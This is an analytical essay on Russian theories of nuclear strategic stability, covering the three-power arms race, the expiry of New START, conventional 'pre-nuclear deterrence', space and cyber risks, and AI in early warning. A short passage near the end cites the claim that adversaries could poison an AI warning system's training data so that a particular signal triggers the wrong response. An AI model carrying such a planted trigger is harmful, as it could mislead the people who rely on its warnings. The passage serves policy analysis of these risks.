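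There is much less doubt that China's arsenal is growing. In 2019, according to Karaganov and Suslov, most Russian and American experts doubted that China's leaders would decide to catch up. A minority forecast 500 to 600 warheads on strategic missiles, submarines and bombers within five years and more than 1,000 by the end of the 2020s. The minority's forecast was close. China has since begun building launch sites, which now number about 350 by Luchina's count.

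Luchina explains this by pointing to China's earlier reliance on a small arsenal, a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and "first-strike uncertainty", meaning that an attacker could never be sure of destroying every Chinese missile. The weakness was that China could not be sure of retaliating either. Luchina puts the number of Chinese missiles able to reach the continental United States at about 135. If 30 per cent survived an attack, about 40 would face the 40 to 60 American interceptors. This comparison is rough, because interceptors often miss and some Chinese missiles carry several warheads. A defence that barely affects Russia's retaliation could therefore matter a great deal to China.

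The United States has already begun to react. Luchina quotes the forecast in the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review that by the 2030s the country would, for the first time in its history, face two major nuclear powers as potential adversaries. In 2023 a congressional commission proposed building up American strategic forces to contain both. The United States is now in the position of country A, and an American build-up aimed at China would also change Russia's calculation.

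Whether the United States needs twice as many warheads depends on whether Russia and China would attack together. That is a political question, and Luchina himself describes them as close partners without the prospect of a real alliance. The 1987 article's political parameter covers this question, but none of Kokoshin's recent articles gives a way to estimate how likely two rivals are to join forces. In a three-power world, the required number of warheads can double or halve depending on that likelihood.

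### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting Russian and American strategic forces, took effect in 2011 and capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads. In 2021 the two governments extended it for five years, the only extension it allowed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

New START limited only the United States and Russia, which made a successor harder to agree as China's arsenal grew. The first Trump administration wanted talks that included Beijing. Karaganov and Suslov expected China to refuse any limits until its forces were comparable with those of the other two countries. They suspected that Washington had made the proposal to escape New START and blame Moscow and Beijing.

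Besides setting ceilings, the treaty provided for inspections and data exchanges, which let each side know what the other had. Karaganov and Suslov, who were sceptical of numerical limits, wanted to keep these measures even if the limits disappeared, because governments without reliable information tend to assume the worst. In the illustration, A would have to guess the size of both rivals' arsenals, and would probably guess too high. Each state would then be building partly against weapons that might not exist. Voluntary restraint can keep numbers down for a while, but if nobody can check it, it is a poor substitute for inspections.

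### Whether the concept can be extended

Savelyev argues that strategic stability applies only to Russia and the United States, though he allows at most a theoretical exception for India and Pakistan, with many reservations. He says the two countries must not be allies, since they have to admit that each might have a reason to strike the other first. They must also have roughly equal strategic forces, because only the stronger side of an unequal pair can count on being able to retaliate.

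The concept of strategic stability is hard to apply to China's relations with either Russia or the United States. Savelyev cannot imagine Russia and China signing anything like the 1990 Soviet-American statement, because they would have to treat each other as potential adversaries. For the United States and China to adopt the concept, Washington would have to accept China as a strategic equal, and Beijing would have to accept that others might regard it as a nuclear aggressor. He concedes that if China built up its nuclear forces to the Russian and American level, calculations for each pair might indicate stability, but he doubts that this would be enough for the governments to adopt the concept officially.

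This argument is strong on diplomacy but weaker on stability. Two countries can be unlikely to fight a nuclear war even if they have never signed a statement about it. Luchina recalls that Russian experts saw "latent deterrence" between Russia and China more than a decade ago, because each could quickly retarget its missiles at the other. Savelyev's view that stability requires equal forces also conflicts with Kokoshin's distinction between equilibrium and stability, and with the evidence of the Cuban crisis. Savelyev himself accepts that a country with a small arsenal can deter a great power by threatening its capital, so much of his disagreement with Kokoshin is about whether to call this relationship "deterrence" or "stability".

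Kokoshin's claim that the bilateral concept distracts Moscow and Washington from other nuclear powers is better supported. The Soviet Union and then Russia repeatedly failed to have British and French forces counted in the nuclear balance, and attempts to bring China into arms control have also failed. Kokoshin's definition can describe a system of many powers, but it does not replace the count of two arsenals that made the earlier treaties possible.

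Karaganov and Suslov instead redefine the concept as "multilateral strategic stability", a state of relations in which nuclear powers can prevent any military clash with one another, deliberate or accidental. They include every clash because any of them could grow into a global nuclear war. Some participants in their discussion wanted to extend the old definition to other nuclear states. Under that definition, a war between nuclear powers would not count as a failure of stability if it stayed conventional. Karaganov and Suslov rejected this approach because no mechanism can guarantee that such a war would stay conventional.

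Like Kokoshin, Karaganov and Suslov look beyond a government's decision to strike first, but they set a stricter standard for stability. Their definition counts any clash as a failure, even a brief border clash that might leave Kokoshin's barrier standing. It therefore classes the relationship between India and Pakistan as unstable, although Karaganov and Suslov cite it as a case in which deterrence works because both sides try to keep their clashes limited. Kokoshin's version handles this case better because it allows an analyst to ask how close a clash brought the two countries to nuclear war.

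Karaganov and Suslov advise against new negotiations on limits, partly because conventional weapons can now do strategic damage and nobody can calculate a balance that includes them all. They recommend permanent military communication channels, exchanges on nuclear doctrine, openness about forces and rules of conduct for dangerous encounters. Kokoshin's study of the Cuban crisis supports their emphasis on communication, but his 1987 case for negotiated reductions conflicts with their advice on limits. Communication channels can stop a crisis from escalating, but they do nothing to stop the build-up shown in the table, where each country adds warheads because it can see that its rivals have more.

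Karaganov and Suslov were fairly relaxed about such build-ups. They argued that the nuclear powers' arsenals differ so much that matching numbers makes no sense, and that Russia's new weapons guarantee that it will be able to retaliate for the next ten to fifteen years, whatever the United States does. They wrote that a larger Chinese arsenal would pose no military threat to Russia, but later in the same report they admitted that Chinese forces as large as Russia's or America's might worry Moscow.

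### The arms race among three powers

Luchina, writing six years later, thinks that China and the United States are already in an arms race and that Russia will probably join. He expects this race to be much harder to stop than the Soviet-American one because three governments would have to accept any compromise. The growth of China's arsenal since 2019 supports his view that a race is under way. But his claim about stopping it is a forecast, and he has only the Cold War race to compare it with.

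He treats Russia, China and the United States as a triangle and, using a classification from the political scientist Lowell Dittmer, calls the present arrangement a "stable marriage" of two against one. Russia and China cooperate, and each shares mutual deterrence with the United States. Any American build-up tends to push them closer together, which makes Washington more anxious about facing both. Kokoshin's texts contain the parts of this argument but do not combine them into an account of how three powers react to one another.

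Relations between Russia and China could still break down. China can strike the main cities of European Russia and important bases of Russia's nuclear forces, and Luchina accepts that the Kremlin may become more cautious as the Chinese arsenal grows. He considers a real break unlikely while both countries are in conflict with the United States.

Luchina takes up Bogdanov's proposal for two separate arms control negotiations, one between the United States and Russia and one between the United States and China. The two could differ in scope, but both would aim for roughly equal capabilities and measures to help each side's weapons survive an attack. Russia and China would not negotiate limits with each other, because they trust each other enough to do without them. This avoids having to get three governments to sign one treaty, although each negotiation would still depend on what happened in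 the other.

For Luchina, the greatest obstacle would be a Chinese decision to build up to the New START ceiling, which the United States would not accept. Following Bogdanov, he thinks talks are unlikely until China's forces can survive an attack well enough for China to stay below that ceiling. Under Kokoshin's approach, this might work because a China that could hide or harden more of its missiles would need fewer of them, and the United States would have less reason to add warheads that Russia would then have to take into account. The United States would also have to welcome an improvement in the forces of a country it is trying to contain.

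## How to judge the effect of a new technology

A mobile missile or a submarine at sea protects its owner only while a rival cannot find it, so a new sensor can weaken that protection even if nobody adds a warhead. Kokoshin's texts supply the material for four questions to ask about a new technology, though they do not contain a single checklist. The selection and wording of the questions here are not his.

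1. Does the technology destroy retaliatory forces or stop them from getting through? These are the shares s and p in Trutnev's calculation.
2. Does it blind warning, navigation or command? In the foreword to Kokoshin's 2011 paper, Allison lists the disabling of early-warning, targeting or navigation systems among the challenges to stability that Kokoshin describes.
3. Does it make accidental war more likely? Kokoshin sets out the causes of such a war in the 2013 book.
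4. Does it blur the line between conventional and nuclear war? This problem arises throughout his work on precision weapons.

A single system can do well on one question and badly on another. Horowitz describes an example in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026): Perimeter, a Soviet system from the Cold War. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the order. Leaders who trust such a system have less reason to launch on warning, because killing them would not prevent retaliation. But a fault in it could start a war that no leader had ordered. (Specialists disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.)

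### The four sources of accidental war

Kokoshin identifies four main ways in which a nuclear war could begin by accident:

- technical faults in early-warning systems or in the control of nuclear weapons
- a badly organised flow of information to the people who make decisions
- human misreading of the incoming data
- a mechanical slip or nervous breakdown by someone who is exhausted or ill

He considers a combination of these the most dangerous. He also warns of "strategic resonance", in which unintended actions by both sides reinforce each other.

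A false alarm in 1983 shows why combinations matter. The Soviet warning system Oko reported incoming American missiles. As Horowitz recounts, Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned instead of reporting an attack. If Petrov had been too tired to think clearly, or if the signal had gone straight to the leadership, nothing at that stage would have stopped the error.

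Kokoshin's remedies are mostly about people and procedures. He wants leaders to keep checking what he calls "human-machine" systems, and he wants regular exercises that include the head of state and the person who would take over. He argues that even an accidental war can result from bad policy, for example in choosing staff or control equipment. An analyst therefore has to judge a new warning system together with its operators and their rules. This is especially important because, according to Kokoshin's 2024 article, Russian missiles in silos can launch within tens of seconds of an order.

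### Precision weapons and pre-nuclear deterrence

Kokoshin writes most fully about long-range precision weapons with conventional warheads, which he has both analysed and advocated. He recalls that in the early 1980s some specialists, including the Soviet deputy defence minister V.M. Shabanov, noticed that conventional weapons were becoming accurate and powerful enough to approach low-yield nuclear ones. In the 1990s he and colleagues in the defence ministry and the Security Council worked on using such weapons for deterrence, while Russian industry was developing the Kh-555 and Kh-101 air-launched cruise missiles. He published the idea openly in 2003, calling it pre-nuclear deterrence.

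If a stronger conventional force attacked Russia, Russia would first threaten to strike targets of high value to the attacker's security, possibly far from the battlefield. It would then strike them if the attack continued. Kokoshin wants Russia's leaders to present such a strike as a last warning before the selective use of relatively low-yield nuclear weapons.

The ability to reply with conventional weapons is meant to deny the opponent escalation dominance, the ability to raise a conflict to a level at which the other side has no good reply. If Russia could answer a limited precision attack only with nuclear weapons, it would have to either accept the damage or start a nuclear war, and the attacker might reasonably expect it to accept the damage. A conventional reply gives Russia another option and makes the attacker less confident of controlling what happens next. Kokoshin also wants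 Russia's defence plans to cover escalation and de-escalation, including measured demonstrations of force.

Russia added non-nuclear deterrence to its military doctrine in 2014, five years after Kokoshin, Potapov and Savelyev made proposals on it. Article 8 describes it as a set of foreign-policy, military and military-technical measures to prevent aggression against Russia by non-nuclear means. Article 32 makes strategic deterrence, both nuclear and non-nuclear, a main peacetime task of the armed forces. These provisions are broader than Kokoshin's proposal because they include diplomacy. As he reports them, they also do not describe a conventional strike as the last warning before nuclear use. They are good evidence that the government accepted the general idea, but not that it adopted his sequence of steps.

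Kokoshin considers pre-nuclear deterrence much harder to arrange, in many respects, than nuclear deterrence. Part of the reason is that a 100-kiloton nuclear warhead releases about 200,000 times as much energy as half a tonne of conventional explosive. A nuclear warhead that lands 200 metres off target in a city still causes a catastrophe, while a conventional one probably misses the building it was meant to destroy. An attacker using conventional weapons therefore has to know which building matters, guide a missile to it and check afterwards whether the strike worked.

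For this reason, pre-nuclear deterrence depends even more than nuclear deterrence on reconnaissance, targeting and satellite navigation. Kokoshin regards the development of GLONASS, Russia's satellite navigation system, as an important step towards pre-nuclear deterrence. He also wants planners to work through many political and military scenarios, using carefully tested computer models.

It is also unclear how much conventional damage would deter anyone. Kokoshin agrees with two Russian specialists, V.M. Burenok and O.B. Achasov, who wrote in 2007 that the damage must clearly exceed the gains from aggression. But conventional strikes do far less damage than nuclear ones, so a determined government is more likely to decide it can bear them. Kokoshin says that Russia's operations in Syria and Ukraine convincingly demonstrated its precision weapons as a means of fighting, but this does not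 establish that the threat of using them deters. Ukraine kept fighting through years of missile strikes, and after so many, an opponent might not recognise the next one as a special warning.

### How a conventional strike could be misread

The opponent might also mistake a conventional strike for a nuclear one. The Kh-555 is a modernised version of the Kh-55, a cruise missile built to carry a nuclear warhead, and a radar operator can't tell which type of warhead an approaching missile carries. Kokoshin proposes preparing the strike politically so that its meaning is clear, but this works only if the message arrives in time and the opponent believes it. The two governments would have to communicate during a war, when trust is low and communications may be failing.

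If Russia warns that it will use nuclear weapons next, even an opponent who understands the warning correctly has a reason to attack those weapons before Russia can use them. In *Cyber Factors of Strategic Stability* (2020), Karasev argues that an attack with precise hypersonic weapons equipped with artificial intelligence (AI) may create incentives for a nuclear first strike in response. He gives no detailed scenario, but a last warning creates this danger whether or not the missiles are hypersonic.

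The choice of targets could reduce this risk. A strike on an arms factory leaves the opponent's nuclear forces intact, while a strike on a command post or early-warning radar might look like the start of an attempt to disarm the opponent. Kokoshin writes about high-value targets but does not exclude those that serve nuclear forces. The Burenok and Achasov formula, which he endorses, covers pre-emptive as well as retaliatory strikes, so a rival would have to worry about such an attack even before it had fired anything.

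Pre-nuclear deterrence is therefore most likely to help in a slow crisis, when leaders need an alternative to nuclear weapons and have time to explain what they are doing. In a fast war it could have the opposite effect. Horowitz reasons that if governments expect to lose a conventional war within hours, they may prepare to launch on warning or give local commanders advance permission to fire. Adding a round of precision strikes could increase this fear.

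### Space and cyber weapons

In the 2024 article, Kokoshin writes that military activity in space and cyberspace has added new dimensions to strategic stability, but he only partly develops this idea. On space-based missile defence, he says only that Russia's existing countermeasures would still be useful if the United States returned to the idea.

He also describes Russia's space surveillance system, which monitors foreign reconnaissance satellites. Commanders can use its data to camouflage mobile missiles and move them out of danger. This raises s without directly threatening anyone. But a country also needs tracking data to attack satellites, so a rival may not see the system as purely defensive.

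Attacks on satellites raise the questions of both blinding and blurring. If Russia relies on satellites to guide conventional missiles, an opponent has a strong reason to jam or destroy them. The same attack might damage systems that Russia uses to detect a nuclear attack or command its nuclear forces. Horowitz notes that shared command systems could put nuclear forces at risk even in a purely conventional war. An attempt to stop cruise missiles could then look to Russia like preparation for a nuclear first strike. Pre-nuclear deterrence increases this danger because it makes satellites more valuable targets. Countries could reduce the danger by keeping their nuclear and conventional systems separate.

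Kokoshin's texts contain little on cyberattacks. In their preface to the 2013 book, Baluyevsky, Volodin and Potapov say only that military communications and command now have to be considered in the context of cyberwar, in peacetime as well as wartime.

Karasev explains that specially built equipment with no connection to public networks is relatively hard to attack. He cites a 2016 American audit that put the average age of US defence systems, including those controlling land-based missiles, at 53 years. Russia and the United States have both been replacing old equipment with digital systems, which can introduce new weaknesses. This matters for Kokoshin's theory because the same upgrade can both speed up communication in a crisis and give an intruder a way in.

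An intruder in a warning system could hide a real attack or fake one. Even spying could be destabilising, because a government that finds foreign code in its command network may not know whether the code steals information or would block a launch. If it fears that its weapons will not work later, it has a reason to use them sooner. Karasev adds that the source of a cyberattack is very difficult to identify, a problem that grows with the number of nuclear powers.

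### Kokoshin on artificial intelligence

Kokoshin's statements on AI are cautious and mostly concern subjects other than nuclear stability. In 2019 he listed uses in law enforcement, disaster response, cybersecurity and the armed forces. He was interested in using AI at every stage of military decision-making, from processing information to checking that units had carried out an order, and he hoped it would let commanders complete this cycle faster than events unfolded. He reported the hypothesis that AI could change warfare as much as combat aircraft or even atomic weapons had, but said this hypothesis needed thorough research. He also called for special studies of AI's risks, especially those from autonomous systems.

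In *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, Puranen and Kukkola (2025) cite a 2020 article by Kokoshin for the view that AI is both a tool of deterrence and a threat to it. But his 2024 article on deterrence does not mention AI. In these texts, Kokoshin recognises the connection but does not work out how AI would affect retaliation, warning or the barrier to nuclear war.

Other Russian military writers have gone further. Puranen and Kukkola studied Russian military journals and related publications from 2014 to 2024 and identified seven common assumptions about AI. One is that AI affects strategic stability through nuclear command, early warning, missile defence, precision weapons and cyberwarfare. The Russian writers fear that AI could enable a first strike that disarms a country or kills its leadership. Puranen and Kukkola find that Russian writers see AI more as a threat than an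 opportunity, while Chinese writers see it as a chance to overtake the United States. They caution that debates in Russian journals do not fully match what the armed forces are preparing for.

Puranen and Kukkola also find signs that Russian writers see AI as an asymmetric response. Kokoshin prefers such responses, but they can be destabilising. Hardening a silo is asymmetric and threatens nobody, but a cheap AI system that finds a rival's expensive submarines would also be asymmetric, and it would weaken that rival's ability to retaliate. Whether a response is stabilising depends on how it affects the other side's forces, not on how cheap or unusual it is.

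### What the four questions imply for AI

Kokoshin argues that a disarming strike on Russia would be senseless, partly because its mobile missiles are hard to find and its submarines have become quieter. AI could weaken both protections. Horowitz describes how drones could watch mobile launchers continuously while algorithms combine the images with other intelligence. Sensors in narrow sea passages, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could help track submarines.

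An attacker that finds a launcher must still destroy it. If a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and an incoming missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the launcher can be up to 20 kilometres from where the drone saw it. The attacker would have to keep tracking it, redirect the missile in flight and do the same for every other launcher at almost the same time. Horowitz is also sceptical about tracking submarines, because underwater drones have limited power and communicate poorly. His doubts are convincing when applied to a complete disarming strike. But AI could lower s without reducing it to zero, and even a modest reduction would matter to a country with few missiles.

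AI could help early warning by detecting launches faster and giving leaders more time to think. Karasev similarly argues that better analysis of sensor data could reduce the risk of an erroneous launch on warning, which is especially relevant to Russia. But AI also makes errors. In experiments Karasev cites, tiny changes to an image completely altered what a recognition system identified. He also warns that an adversary could corrupt the training data so that a particular signal later triggers the wrong response.

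The training data is a problem even without sabotage. Kokoshin wrote in 2019 that AI systems learn from precedents and need the fullest possible descriptions of them. No such record exists for large nuclear missile attacks, so developers would have to train a warning system on simulated ones, as Horowitz points out. The system's reliability would then depend on whether a real attack, or an unusual false alarm, resembled the simulations.

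Horowitz also worries about automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine and stop looking for its mistakes. Some invented numbers show how a more accurate machine can make accidental war more likely. Suppose an old warning system gives one false alarm a year, and officers wrongly pass on 1 per cent of them as real. A false report then reaches the leadership about once in 100 years. A new AI system gives a false alarm only once in ten years, but the officers trust it so much that they pass on half of them, so a false report reaches the leadership about once in 20 years. That is five times as often, even though the machine makes a tenth as many mistakes, because the officers' errors are no longer independent of the machine's.

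There are good reasons to expect caution. Horowitz notes that armed forces want weapons that work and leaders want to control nuclear use themselves. France, China, Britain and the United States have all said they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons, but Horowitz does not list Russia among them. Such promises also do not rule out AI in warning systems, where it could influence a decision before any human makes one. Horowitz stresses that there is not yet enough evidence to tell whether AI will strengthen or weaken stability, and he deliberately leaves out general-purpose AI that could tackle new problems by designing its own methods.

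Kokoshin's central prediction is that governments confident in their ability to retaliate will take fewer risks with AI in nuclear systems. Such confidence likewise reduces the temptation to launch on warning. But AI may undermine that confidence. If a government believes a rival can track its submarines with AI, it may automate its response even if the tracking does not work.
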